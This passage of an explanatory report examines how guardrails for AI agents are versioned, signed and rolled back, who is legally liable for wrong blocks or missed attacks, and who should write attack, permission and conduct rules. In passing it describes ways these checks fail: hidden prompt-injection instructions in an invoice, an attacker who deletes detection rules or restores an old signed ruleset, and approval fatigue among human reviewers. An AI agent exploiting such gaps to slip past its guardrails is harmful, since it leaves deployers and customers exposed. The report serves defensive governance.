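| Ruleset | Its version, plus the identifier and revision of the rule that matched | The vendor could remove the domain from its list |
| Engine | The exact version of the program | A new version might read the blind-copy field differently |
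| Model | The exact model, its instructions and its settings | A new model could give the address a lower risk score |
| Threshold | The score needed to block at that moment | An administrator could raise it |
| Local exceptions | Every exception in force at that moment | The deployer could add the domain as a trusted supplier |

The company also needs the answers from any outside service that the guardrail consulted. For instance, if a rule blocks domains less than 30 days old, a domain it blocks today will pass a month later even though nobody has changed the rule.

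A rule identifier alone doesn't show which wording of the rule an engine applied. ATR's minimum requirements don't include reporting the rule's revision or the ruleset's version, so an engine can comply with ATR and still omit this information. ATR keeps better records of its own benchmarks, tying each result to particular versions and storing old results in files that it doesn't overwrite.

A public changelog can show customers when and why a vendor changed a rule. Sysdig's *Falco Changelog 2025* (2025) covers rules for Falco, a tool that detects suspicious activity on servers. The entry for 23 December gives a version number and names three rules that Sysdig changed to reduce false positives.

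Hosted guardrails need such records even more, because they run on the vendor's computers and the deployer usually has no copy of the old version. Suppose a hosted guardrail blocks the email because its risk score is 0.82 and the threshold is 0.80. The vendor then replaces the model without announcing it. When the deployer resubmits the email, it scores 0.74 and the guardrail allows it. The deployer can't tell whether the vendor corrected a mistake or introduced one.

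A missing record also leaves 32 (2^5) possible combinations of old and new parts to investigate if the ruleset, engine, model, threshold and exceptions have each changed once since the email. A deployer that kept a log can reconstruct its own threshold and exceptions, but only the vendor can test the remaining eight combinations of ruleset, engine and model.

A version number is useful only if it covers everything that affects the verdict, including data and models on the vendor's servers. Antivirus engines on VirusTotal sometimes changed their verdicts while their version number stayed the same.

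Even with a complete record, an investigator may not be able to reproduce a language model's verdict, because a model can give different answers to the same question. The guardrail should therefore also save the model's original output. The investigator can then run the case many times to find out whether the block was typical of that model or rare.

These records contain the same private emails and customer data as the agent's work, so keeping them forever is itself risky. A deployer could store the inputs under its own control while the vendor keeps the old rules and models. The two would then have to cooperate to reproduce a verdict and agree in advance on how long to keep their parts.

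### Signing, pinning, rollback and expiry

A vendor can digitally sign each update so that customers' software can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it since. WatchGuard reports that its product rejects software updates and malware signature files if the digital signature or hash is wrong. Signing protects against an attacker who changes a file on its way to the customer. It wouldn't have prevented the CrowdStrike or McAfee failures, because the vendors issued the faulty files themselves.

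Signing also gives little protection if an attacker takes over the author's account or signing key. They could then publish a new version of the guardrail's ruleset that removes the rule that would catch their next attack, or adds one that blocks a competitor's domain. A deleted rule is probably harder to notice, since users see no error and the agents keep working. Important rulesets would be safer if two people had to approve each release and reviewers could see which rules had been removed as well as added. ATR has only one maintainer, so it can't yet require a second maintainer's approval.

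A customer who pins a ruleset keeps using one version until someone chooses another. Gen's reviewer noted that Lin's weekly job identified one of its outside programs by a tag, a label that the program's owner can move to different code. A hash identifies the exact contents, so a customer who pins by hash gets either the same code or an error.

Pinning a ruleset to one version makes verdicts easier to reproduce and gives the company time to test new versions, but it also keeps out rules for new attacks. A company that pins its ruleset and then forgets about it may be worse off than one that accepts every update. Setting a date for the next review reduces this risk. The company can also pin only its permission rules, which should change only when its own work changes, and let attack rules update after a short delay.

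**Rollback.** A hosted guardrail is easier to roll back than the CrowdStrike and McAfee updates were, because the vendor can restore the old rules on its own servers. But rollback doesn't undo what happened in the meantime. If a faulty update let an agent send a confidential email, the recipient still has it. If the update wrongly blocked 2,000 customer refunds, someone has to find and process them, which is another reason to log the ruleset version with every verdict.

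An attacker could also misuse rollback to restore a known weakness. An old ruleset may have a valid signature but lack rules for recent attacks, so an engine that accepts any signed version could let the attacker reinstall it. The engine should refuse an older version unless an authorised administrator requests it, and it should record who made the request.

Authors need a way to retire rules as well as release them. Emerging Threats can set a review date for a new intrusion rule. ATR lets authors mark a rule as deprecated, and engines that follow its specification must then stop using the rule unless a customer opts back in. But an engine with a pinned copy of the rules won't receive the change until someone updates that copy, so the deployer may keep enforcing a rule its author has deprecated.

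Exceptions need expiry dates too, and only the deployer knows how long each one should last. The exception for the new supplier with a two-week-old domain is needed for only about 16 days, until the domain is 30 days old. If it stays in force after that, it could let an agent write to the domain years later, after the supplier has abandoned it and a stranger has re-registered it.

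## Who is answerable for a wrong block or a missed attack

If a deployer writes an exception for a supplier's domain and forgets about it, its agent may later email a customer's records to a stranger who has taken over the domain. The deployer can hardly blame the guardrail's vendor for that. Responsibility is less clear in most cases, because one company may have written the rule, another built the engine and a third set the threshold, and each can blame the others.

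A wrong block often hurts an outsider, such as a small company whose delivery-tracking tool a guardrail labels malicious, and that company often has no contract with the guardrail vendor. A missed attack mostly hurts the deployer and its customers, and the deployer can at least argue about the terms of its contract with the vendor.

### What a wrongly blocked company can ask for

A toolmaker whose tool is blocked could ask the rule's author to correct the rule or show the evidence for it, the engine vendor to identify the rule and stop enforcing it, and each deployer to make an exception. A company is generally free to decide which tools its agents use, so a deployer who refuses has probably done nothing wrong. If these requests fail, the toolmaker could sue whoever wrote or distributed the label. The closest precedents are American lawsuits against antivirus vendors.

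Zango gave people free videos, games and music if they installed its software, which showed them advertisements as they browsed. Kaspersky's product classified the software as adware and blocked it. According to Zango, customers who wanted to keep its programs kept getting the same warning because the checkbox for stopping it didn't work. New customers who clicked "Allow" got a second warning that prevented the installation. Zango said McAfee, Norton and Webroot also warned users about its software but let them ignore the warning.

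Kaspersky relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which is best known for protecting websites from liability for what their users post. Another part of Section 230 protects companies that supply the technical means to block material that the provider or user considers obscene, violent, harassing or "otherwise objectionable". In *Zango, Inc. v. Kaspersky Lab, Inc.* (2009), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, applied this protection to security software. The judges reasoned that an unhappy user could uninstall Kaspersky and buy a less restrictive product. Kaspersky didn't have to offer a way to override the block.

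Zango had failed to argue in time that its software wasn't objectionable, so the court never decided whether the law limits what a vendor can call objectionable. Judge Raymond Fisher agreed with the result but worried that a vendor could block a competitor without its users' knowledge. Users who don't know about a block can't switch products or complain to the blocked company. Agents make unnoticed blocks more likely, because an agent that can't call one delivery-tracking tool may choose another, and the user sees only a finished task.

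### Enigma v. Malwarebytes

Fisher's hypothetical became a real case a few years later. Enigma and Malwarebytes both sell anti-malware software, and for eight years neither flagged the other's products. On 5 October 2016 Malwarebytes changed its criteria for potentially unwanted programs and began to quarantine two Enigma products, SpyHunter and RegHunter. Enigma sued two days later. It alleged that Malwarebytes was retaliating for Enigma's lawsuit against Bleeping Computer, a software review site that earned commissions from Malwarebytes. Malwarebytes said Enigma's products used deceptive tactics to scare people into downloading them.

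The courts have changed direction several times:

| Date | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | District court | Section 230 protects Malwarebytes; case dismissed |
| September 2019, amended that December | Ninth Circuit | Section 230 doesn't protect blocking driven by anticompetitive motives; case revived |
| 2020 | Supreme Court | Declined to hear Malwarebytes' appeal |
| August 2021 | District court | The labels are opinions, so they can't be false advertising; case dismissed |
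| June 2023 | Ninth Circuit | "Malicious" and "threat" can be statements of fact; most of the case revived |
| June 2024 | District court | Refused to dismiss the remaining claims |

In the Ninth Circuit's *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2019), two of the three judges held that Congress wanted to encourage better filters, not help software companies drive each other out of business. They also rejected Enigma's argument that "otherwise objectionable" covers only sexual or violent material, and suggested that spam, malware and adware could qualify. Judge Johnnie Rawlinson dissented, arguing that the law contains no exception for competitors and that only Congress could add one. Her objection to the majority's reading of the text is strong, even if the exception is good policy.

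At this stage of a case, a court assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would justify a lawsuit, so the ruling didn't establish that Malwarebytes had acted from a bad motive.

When the case returned, the district court dismissed it for a different reason. False advertising under the federal Lanham Act requires a false statement of fact, and the judge thought the labels were opinions. Malwarebytes welcomed the decision, quoting the court's observation that users could read its criteria and take a program out of quarantine. But Enigma alleged that its software went back into quarantine when a user tried to launch it again.

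In *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc.* (2023), the Ninth Circuit distinguished between the labels security companies give software. The majority thought "potentially unwanted program" was too vague to be a statement of fact. But when a security company calls software "malicious" or a "threat", customers may reasonably understand that it has identified malware, and someone can check whether that is true. Judge Patrick Bumatay, dissenting, argued that these words cover a spectrum with no verifiable dividing line. The majority's own list of malware included adware, which some people knowingly accept in exchange for free software.

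Both judges are partly right. A program that steals passwords for a criminal is malicious by any sensible definition, and an analyst can prove what it does, but a program that exaggerates minor problems to sell an upgrade is harder to classify. The majority's distinction works better for an attack rule than for a conduct rule, but vendors sometimes apply an attack rule's label to software they merely dislike.

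In December 2016 Enigma released an installer that disabled Malwarebytes' products so that SpyHunter could run. Malwarebytes then blocked every site under Enigma's main domain and called them malicious. Real malware also disables security products, so Malwarebytes had an argument for the block that didn't depend on competition. But Enigma built the installer only after Malwarebytes had started quarantining its software.

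Tushnet (2024), in *Is a free trial version "commercial speech"?*, lists the claims that survived the most recent of these rulings: false advertising, deceptive practices under New York law, and interference with Enigma's business. The judge allowed the false advertising claim, even though a label inside a security product doesn't look much like an advertisement. The labels appeared during a free trial, next to buttons such as "Upgrade Now", so the judge reasoned that they might persuade users to pay for Malwarebytes instead of Enigma. Eight years after Enigma sued, no court had decided whether the labels were false.

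If CrowdStrike's guardrail blocked the delivery-tracking company's tool, CrowdStrike would probably have the immunity that defeated Zango, because it doesn't sell delivery tracking. Microsoft sells an agent platform, a guardrail and many of the services that agents use, so a rival could try to use the exception for competitors if Microsoft's guardrail blocked its tool. Courts outside the western states don't have to follow either decision, and a court could also find that a tool isn't the kind of material the law covers.

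The wording of a block also affects the vendor's legal risk. "This tool is malicious" is a claim about the toolmaker, while "Your company doesn't allow this tool" describes the deployer's policy, which the deployer can state without proving anything about the tool. A vendor worried about lawsuits might start calling real malware "potentially unwanted", which would be legally safer but less useful to the customer.

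### Whether liability weakens protection

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University who helped file a brief supporting Malwarebytes' appeal to the Supreme Court, thinks these rulings make everyone less safe. In *The 9th Circuit Keeps Trying to Ruin Cybersecurity*, he argues that the cost of a long lawsuit gives a vendor a reason to approve any doubtful program whose maker might sue, especially if the maker can claim to be a competitor. Scareware makers can easily claim this because their programs often pose as security software. Bumatay's dissent gives a similar warning, and so does a Harvard Law Review comment, *Enigma Software Group USA, LLC v. Malwarebytes, Inc*. The comment's main criticism of the dissent, however, is that the dissent could lead courts to protect AI output as speech.

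The argument has force because a vendor sued over a block pays legal costs even if it wins, while the benefit of blocking one more dubious program is spread over millions of customers, none of whom will credit the vendor for it. If vendors were liable for wrong blocks but not for missed attacks, they would be pushed toward allowing the program in every borderline case.

The objection to complete immunity is that it would protect the vendor Fisher described, which secretly blocks a competitor. The Ninth Circuit majority added that people choose a security product trusting it to block what they want blocked, and wouldn't expect it to remove something valuable to hurt a rival. Switching products, the remedy in *Zango*, doesn't help someone who never learns about the block. It also helps less when a company has built its agents on one platform and can't easily replace the guardrail.

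The exception for competitors is narrower than Goldman's warning may suggest, since most blocked software doesn't compete with the product that blocked it. Its weakness is that it depends on motive. A plaintiff can easily allege a bad motive, but a court can't test the allegation until the parties have exchanged evidence. Dated records of who proposed a rule, what evidence they had and who approved it would then help a vendor, but they wouldn't get the case dismissed at the start.

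In *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, Goldman also identifies a problem with the 2024 ruling. The same label appears in the free trial and the paid product, and Goldman asks how it can be an advertisement before a customer pays and something else afterwards. Goldman predicts that most security vendors will never again flag one another's products, even when a product deserves it. That prediction seems too strong, but an agent guardrail has to be able to flag another vendor's security tool if attackers have taken it over.

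### Appeals to the vendor

Most disputes never reach a court. Goldman's *Anti-Spyware Company Protected by 47 USC 230(c)(2)* noted after the Zango ruling that a blocked company could no longer use a lawsuit to change its classification, but that most reputable vendors had their own procedures for correcting mistakes. Microsoft, for example, has a web page where software developers can request another analysis of a file that Microsoft's antivirus product has wrongly flagged.

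The vendor usually decides appeals against its own blocks. According to Enigma's complaint, summarised in the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant’s Renewed Motion to Dismiss Second Amended Complaint*, an Enigma affiliate released SpyHunter 5 in June 2018 and Malwarebytes began to block it two months later. The affiliate asked for an explanation and a review, but says it received no formal explanation and the label stayed. A vendor may have good reasons to keep some evidence secret, since malware developers also submit appeals to find out how their software was detected. But it could still name the criterion that the program failed.

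Agent guardrails mostly offer recourse to customers, who can adjust or test a vendor's detectors. A company whose tool is flagged can do neither. Agent Threat Rules (ATR) accepts reports of false positives from anyone, but even after ATR corrects a rule, the outsider who reported it has to wait for each product that copied the rule to update its copy.

A useful appeal would need to start with a notice to the toolmaker, whose contact details are often in the tool's listing. It would also need a rule identifier, a deadline and a reviewer who didn't write the rule. Small toolmakers can't afford eight years in court, so this procedure will probably matter more to them than any ruling on Section 230.

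### Contracts and the lawsuits after the CrowdStrike outage

If a guardrail misses an injected instruction and an agent sends a customer's records to an attacker, the customer's most obvious claim is against the deployer, which chose to run the agent and held the records. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024, when it ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger whose fare information from the airline's chatbot was wrong. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

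The deployer can try to recover its losses from the guardrail vendor. But security vendors' standard contracts usually don't promise to stop every attack, and they limit what the vendor will pay, often to the fees for one year or for the length of the subscription. Under a one-year cap, a deployer whose guardrail costs $50,000 a year could recover at most $50,000 of a loss of several million. The deployer also has to show that the vendor did something wrong. A missed attack alone may not prove that, because a guardrail with 90 per cent recall will miss one attack in ten even when nobody has made a mistake.

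The rule's author may be even harder to hold responsible. ATR's MIT licence disclaims all warranties and liability, so a deployer who downloads the rules for free has little basis to sue. If a vendor sold the deployer a product containing those rules, the deployer's claim is against the vendor.

A lawsuit over the July 2024 outage is testing how far such limits hold. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at more than $500 million. It sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court that October, alleging that CrowdStrike had sent the faulty file even though Delta had turned off automatic updates. In May 2025 the judge let Delta proceed with its claims of gross negligence and computer trespass and part of its fraud claim. CrowdStrike's lawyer said Delta would recover single-digit millions of dollars at most, if it won at all.

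Courts often refuse to enforce a contractual limit on liability for gross negligence. Delta has an unusually good argument for gross negligence because a test on a single computer would have revealed the fault. A deployer whose guardrail missed a new kind of prompt injection would rarely have such clear evidence. It would have a better case if the vendor had known about the attack for months without releasing a rule to block it, or had released an update that accidentally switched a detector off.

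People without a contract have had less success in court. In 2025, a federal judge in Texas dismissed a lawsuit by airline passengers against CrowdStrike because federal airline law overrode their claims. The same court dismissed a lawsuit by CrowdStrike's shareholders in early 2026 because they hadn't shown that the company meant to mislead them.

Insurance may not cover the losses from a wrong block or a missed attack. American Banker cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re which found that American lawsuits related to generative AI rose by 978 per cent between 2021 and 2025, while standard policies left significant gaps in coverage. The percentage is so large partly because there were few such lawsuits in 2021, but a deployer should still find out what its policy excludes before relying on a guardrail.

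### The new EU rules on defective products

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets some injured people claim compensation without relying on a contract or proving negligence. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on the vendor's servers, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous directive, although an update that substantially changes one can bring it under the new rules. A vendor can't exclude this liability in its terms.

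The injured person has to show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as a guardrail's is, a court must take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. A missed attack doesn't automatically make a guardrail defective, because the test is still the safety that people are entitled to expect. But a vendor that advertises 99 per cent recall may raise that expectation.

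A manufacturer is also responsible for a defect caused by an update under its control, and for failing to supply an update the product needed to remain safe. It isn't responsible if the owner didn't install the update. A deployer who pinned an old ruleset could therefore weaken a claim against the vendor, even though the person who suffered the damage had no say in the decision.

Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for professional purposes. A family may have a claim if an agent deletes their photographs, but they probably need data protection law if it leaks their bank statements. A company that loses money through a missed attack can't use the directive, and neither can a toolmaker that loses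 sales through a wrong block.

Suppose a company sells families an agent with a commercial guardrail that uses ATR's free, open-source rules. The company is the manufacturer of the product, and the guardrail vendor can also be liable as the manufacturer of a defective component. Free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity is exempt, so ATR's maintainer, Adam Lin, would probably not be liable for a bad rule. The guardrail vendor would be answerable for it as if it had written the rule.

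That exemption may not cover everything Lin offers. Rules written under a paid ATR contract look much more like commercial activity, even if anyone can later download them for free.

A ruleset might also fall outside the directive because the directive's introduction excludes pure information, such as the contents of an e-book, and mere source code. An ATR rule is a text file, but an engine acts on it automatically, so it resembles software more than a book. Courts haven't had a chance to decide this. The answer matters less if a vendor has built the rules into a product, because the product as a whole can then be defective.

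Each member state has to put the directive into its own law by the same December date, and claimants will sue under that national law, which won't be identical across states. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Vendors are likely to raise this defence often when the attack was new, but member states may remove it under certain conditions.

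The directive also makes record-keeping more important. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. A vendor that can't reconstruct which rules and model it was running on the day of the attack would have trouble defending itself.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act mostly sets duties that regulators enforce. Anyone who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, but an injured person can't use it to claim compensation directly. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025.

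The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on the providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or decide who gets credit. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must manage its risks, document it and make sure it keeps logs. A deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep the logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers moved to postpone them, to December 2027 for most of the uses the Act lists. An agent that only sends routine emails would usually fall outside the high-risk category.

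A guardrail vendor is normally a supplier to the provider. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to meet its duties. For a recruitment agent, that could include the guardrail's error rates and a record of rule changes. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, so a provider that uses ATR's rules has to do the checking itself. A deployer whose changes make a system high-risk also takes on the provider's duties.

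Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose AI models have had to tell companies that build on their models what the models can and can't do. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks and report serious incidents. None of these duties makes a model developer responsible for a rule that a guardrail vendor wrote.

### US bank guidance that leaves agents out

American bank regulators have long expected banks to check the models they use, including ones they buy. In April 2026 the three main federal regulators replaced their guidance on this. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, explains that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance also excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical theory behind it.

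The guidance could therefore cover only part of a bank's guardrail. It excludes a rule that blocks email to outside addresses. A statistical classifier that gives each tool call a risk score might count as a model, in which case the bank would have principles to follow for validating a vendor's product. If the score comes from a generative model, the guidance doesn't apply. It always excludes the agent, which creates most of the risk.

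A bank is still responsible for systems that the guidance leaves out. Joshi and colleagues point to a footnote which affirms that each institution must govern them. The guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers, and the OCC won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. But the consultancy KPMG explains that supervisors can still act if weak risk management leads to unsafe practices or a violation of the law. A bank whose agent sent customers' money to a criminal would therefore have a weak defence if it argued that it had no guidance on testing guardrails.

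The regulators planned to ask banks formally about their use of AI, including agents. The Financial Express later reported that the regulators were already questioning banks in private but had not yet told them what to do.

For now, each bank has to decide internally who is responsible, and many may not have done so. Joshi and colleagues describe financial firms where the product team owns the model, engineers own the infrastructure and the compliance department owns the policy. These firms gradually relax the requirement for human confirmation, until an agent that began as a cautious trial can act mostly on its own. When someone later challenges one of its decisions, no team can work out who authorised it.

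## Which author suits which kind of rule

A bank could avoid this confusion by deciding in advance who may write and change each of its agent's rules, and which rules to take from outside. The table compares the six kinds of author the bank can choose from by what they know, who bears the consequences of their mistakes, what might bias them and what right they have to decide for other people. The ratings are rough, since a well-run community project may know more about attacks than a small vendor.

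| Author | Knowledge of attacks | Knowledge of the deployer's work | Who pays for errors | Main conflict of interest | Right to decide for others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | High for its own models | Low | Mostly deployers and users | Judges its own product's failures | Low |
| Guardrail vendor | High | Low | Customers and blocked outsiders | Can flag competitors | Low |
| Open community | Uneven | Low | Whoever uses the rules | Contributors' employers and sponsors | Medium, if affected people take part |
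| Deployer | Usually low | High | The deployer and its customers | Earns more from a less restricted agent | High for its own systems, low for public values |
| Standards or industry body | High, but slow to publish | Low | Everyone who adopts the standard | Large members can dominate | Medium |
| Legislature or regulator | Low | Low | The public | Governments have their own secrets to protect | High, within its borders |

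### The case for each author

Model developers see how people attack and misuse the same model across thousands of customers. If a failure is similar across customers and a rule outside the model can catch it, the developer could often write that rule before anyone else knew about the problem. But a developer that overlooked a weakness while training a model may overlook it again while writing the rules. In Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025), Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee argue more broadly that when only a few organisations design the rules, "blind spots become systemic" and users can't see or contest the failures.

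OpenAI partly met this objection by releasing gpt-oss-safeguard, which applies whatever policy its user writes. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said in ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* that everyone should be able to study, modify and reuse safety tools. Pistilli and Kaffee welcomed the release but noted that the policies and examples behind OpenAI's own safety systems were still private. A developer's evidence about attacks on its models would help anyone writing rules, even if the developer wrote none itself.

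Guardrail vendors can see attacks on many companies' models, and they employ people to write rules full time. Proofpoint makes this case for its paid intrusion rules. It is a good argument for having vendors write attack rules, if their customers face similar attacks and the vendors learn of their mistakes. But much of the harm from a rule that raises many false alarms falls on customers. Vendors can reply that bad rules would lose them customers. That pressure doesn't help a toolmaker whose tool is wrongly blocked, and it is weaker still for conduct rules, because a customer may be happy with a detector that is unfair to someone else.

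Pistilli and Kaffee would give open communities a larger role. They ask for shared lists of risks, public registries of community-developed safeguards, tests open to non-experts as well as expert attackers, and governance that includes more than companies. They assume that risks and values differ between settings, which is true, and that people who would be harmed by a blind spot are more likely to notice it if they can read the rules and take part.

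Even when anyone can help write the rules, people often don't. Agent Threat Rules (ATR) is open to contributions from anyone, but one unpaid maintainer runs it. Pistilli and Kaffee could reply that they are asking for funded institutions and partnerships, not just a public code repository. They leave open who would vote in such an institution and what would happen if communities disagreed. A parents' group might want a teenager's chatbot to refuse questions about contraception, while a health charity might want it to answer them. Hugging Face, where the article appeared, hosts open models and benefits when safety tools are open, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

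The deployer has the best claim to write permission rules because it knows what it has authorised. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post on agent identity, advises companies to limit an agent's access according to business value and their tolerance for risk. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) also leaves the risk assessment to whoever adopts its recommendations. ROOST also wants organisations to apply their own content policies, partly so they can respond quickly to new harms.

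This assumes that someone at the deployer knows what the agent should be allowed to do and resists the gradual loosening that Joshi and colleagues describe at financial firms. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) tries to prevent this by making agents earn their permissions at four levels:

- An "Intern" can only read and report.
- A "Junior" recommends actions, and a person approves each one.
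- A "Senior" acts within limits, for example by paying refunds, and tells people afterwards.
- A "Principal" works alone within an approved area.

To become a Senior, an agent needs at least four weeks as a Junior, with people accepting more than 95 per cent of its recommendations. The technical owner, the security team and the business owner must all approve the promotion. A risk committee must also approve any promotion to Principal. A Principal automatically loses that level after a significant incident.

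The acceptance rate is a weak basis for promotion. NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests learn to click "allow" without thinking. A tired reviewer accepts nearly everything, so the agent's score improves as supervision gets worse. The framework lists approval fatigue among the risks of the Junior level but doesn't adjust the score for it. A bank could mix deliberately wrong recommendations with the real ones and check how many the reviewers reject. Even if the score were accurate, an agent that handled 1,000 refunds a day and scored just above 95 per cent would get nearly 50 of them wrong.

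A standards or industry body can give competitors a common rule that auditors can check and no single vendor controls. The case for using one depends on whether its members represent the people the rule affects, and whether the subject changes slowly enough for a standard to stay useful. Joshi and colleagues point out that agent standards tend to specify what a company must control but not how. Their example is AIUC-1, a certification standard whose control B006 requires companies to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". A bank that adopts B006 still has to decide which actions are unauthorised.

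Membership of standards bodies is also a problem. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advises financial institutions that those who engage early may help shape practical standards before these affect procurement and supervision. That is good advice for a bank, but a toolmaker with four employees probably has nobody watching for comment deadlines, and the bank's customers certainly have nobody doing so. A standards body could reserve seats for such people and concentrate on rule formats, test methods and error reporting, which change more slowly than attacks do.

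Legislatures have the strongest claim to write conduct rules for everyone, because voters can remove legislators. EU lawmakers, for example, banned AI systems that cause significant harm by exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour. No guardrail vendor could claim the same right to impose that rule. But laws take years to write and don't apply outside the legislature's jurisdiction. A government that can dictate a guardrail's rules could also order an exemption for its own intelligence agencies.

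Supporters of legislation can reply that a law only needs to define the harm and provide a way to settle disputes, while engineers work out how to detect the harm. This still leaves engineers a good deal of power. The EU's ban doesn't specify how a guardrail should recognise exploitation in a conversation, so whoever writes the detector has to interpret the law.

### Dividing the work

No author is well placed to write all three kinds of rule, which is the main argument for dividing the work. A shared body would maintain attack rules, with contributions from vendors, model developers and volunteers. Each deployer would write its own permission rules. Minimum conduct rules would come from law where it exists and otherwise from a public process. Deployers could add stricter conduct rules.

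*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) suggests a similar mixture for agents that control robots. Safety officers and engineers would write some rules, such as limits on force and forbidden zones, and others would come from robot safety standards and laws. The operator would then refine the rules using records of what the robot did and which legitimate actions the rules refused. In one example, a robot fetching an object in a shared workspace has to grip with less force and move more slowly because people are nearby.

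The researchers also propose using formal methods to find contradictions in the rules, testing the rules against hostile simulated scenarios, then starting with strict limits and relaxing them as confidence grows. They did not test these ideas about authorship. In simulations, their system stopped 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, but the researchers themselves had defined which actions were unauthorised. They acknowledge that a poorly specified policy will block too much or too little, however accurately the system enforces it.

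A company that uses their third method, refinement from experience, will tend to loosen its rules if it relies mainly on records of that experience, because wrong refusals show up in them more reliably than missed attacks do. It also needs simulated attacks to show where the rules are too loose.

Local additions to conduct rules need a limit, or a deployer could add a rule that permits what the minimum forbids. Joshi and colleagues propose that a lower authority should be able to extend a higher authority's rules but not override them, though they consider how to manage such updates formally an unsolved problem. The principle is simple to apply if every rule only blocks actions, because under deny-overrides, where any denial prevails, no local rule can undo a prohibition in the minimum.

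### A bank's customer assistant

Suppose a bank runs an agent that answers customers' questions, refunds fees and makes payments. Many requests fit the division well:

| Request | Rule that decides it | Author |
|---|---|---|
| A customer uploads an invoice with hidden text that tells the agent to reveal account details | Attack rule: ignore and report hidden instructions | Shared body |
| A customer asks for a $35 late fee back | Permission rule: refund one fee a year, up to $50 | Bank |
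| A customer asks whether to put all their savings into one company's shares | Conduct rule: the minimum forbids misleading advice, and the bank also forbids all investment advice | Public process, then bank |

Suppose a customer pastes in a suspicious email and asks whether it really came from the bank. If the email contains a hidden instruction, the guardrail applies the shared attack rule and blocks the message, so the customer gets no help with a possible fraud. The bank needs an exception that lets the agent read such emails while all the agent's tools are switched off. Deployers must therefore be able to override shared attack rules, but not minimum conduct rules, and they should record who made each exception.

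It is harder to decide who should write the rules for payment scams. A scammer on the phone convinces a customer that their account is unsafe and that they must move $4,000 to a new one. The customer asks the agent to make the payment. No document contains a hidden instruction, so the shared attack rules flag nothing. The money belongs to the customer and the amount is below the bank's $5,000 limit, so the permission rules allow the payment.

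The warning signs are a new payee and an unusually large payment. Only the bank can see these, but outside specialists may know much more about how such scams work. A shared author could write a rule with blanks for the size of the payment and how recently the payee was added, like Sigma's placeholder rules, and the bank could fill them in. Someone would still have to decide how long a bank may delay an adult who insists on spending their own money, which is a question of conduct. If the customer loses the $4,000, the shared author and the bank can each blame the other's part of the rule. They should agree in advance who tests the completed rule, preferably the bank, because it has the payment records.

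Letting a bank extend the public minimum but not override it can also fail. Suppose the minimum requires the agent to tell customers how to complain, and the bank adds a rule that blocks any discussion of legal claims. If a customer asks how to dispute a charge and the agent refuses to answer, the bank has broken the minimum even though it only added a rule. Where the minimum requires the agent to do something, the bank has to check that its own rules don't prevent it.

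Permission rules can loosen over time even when the right people write them. If the product team raises the refund limit from $50 to $500, the cost of 200 mistaken refunds could rise from $10,000 to $100,000. Joshi and colleagues would treat the limit as part of the policy, so changing it would require approval from whoever set it and leave a record. A limit on each refund isn't enough, because an agent could still pay thousands of small ones. The Cloud Security Alliance framework therefore also calls for limits on the number of actions in a given period and on their combined effect.

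A small credit union might have nobody who could write all this. Joshi and colleagues admit that writing policies takes expertise in both governance and formal logic, and suggest that a language model could produce a draft for formal checking. Their system also lets an outsider do more of the work. In one example, a rule forbids agents to read protected health information. The engine uses a shared classification of medical records to infer that the ban covers genetic test results, so the hospital doesn't have to list every type of record. A credit union could use a similar rule for customers' financial data, but the rule would miss mislabeled records.

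### Organisations that could hold shared rules

The Coalition for Secure AI could plausibly maintain attack rules, since it already holds Cisco's CodeGuard rules and operates under OASIS Open. Its *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) covers how companies can identify agents and control their access, but deliberately leaves out content safety. According to Joshi and colleagues, the coalition's design advice recommends policy languages such as Cedar, which a deployer could use for permission rules. But the coalition is an industry group, so a toolmaker appealing against a block might have to appeal to its competitors.

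OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common web security risks, published a top ten for agent applications in December 2025. The list helps rule authors choose what to work on, but an engine can't enforce it. OWASP also hosts the Core Rule Set, a free collection of attack rules for web firewalls, whose volunteers have relevant experience dealing with false positives in rules that block traffic.

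The Linux Foundation mostly looks after code and protocols. Its Open Source Security Foundation received the proposal to take on Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit. Its Agentic AI Foundation, launched in December 2025, looks after the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. A foundation like this can keep an engine out of one company's control, but it usually leaves technical decisions to each project's maintainers, many of whom may work for the company that donated the code.

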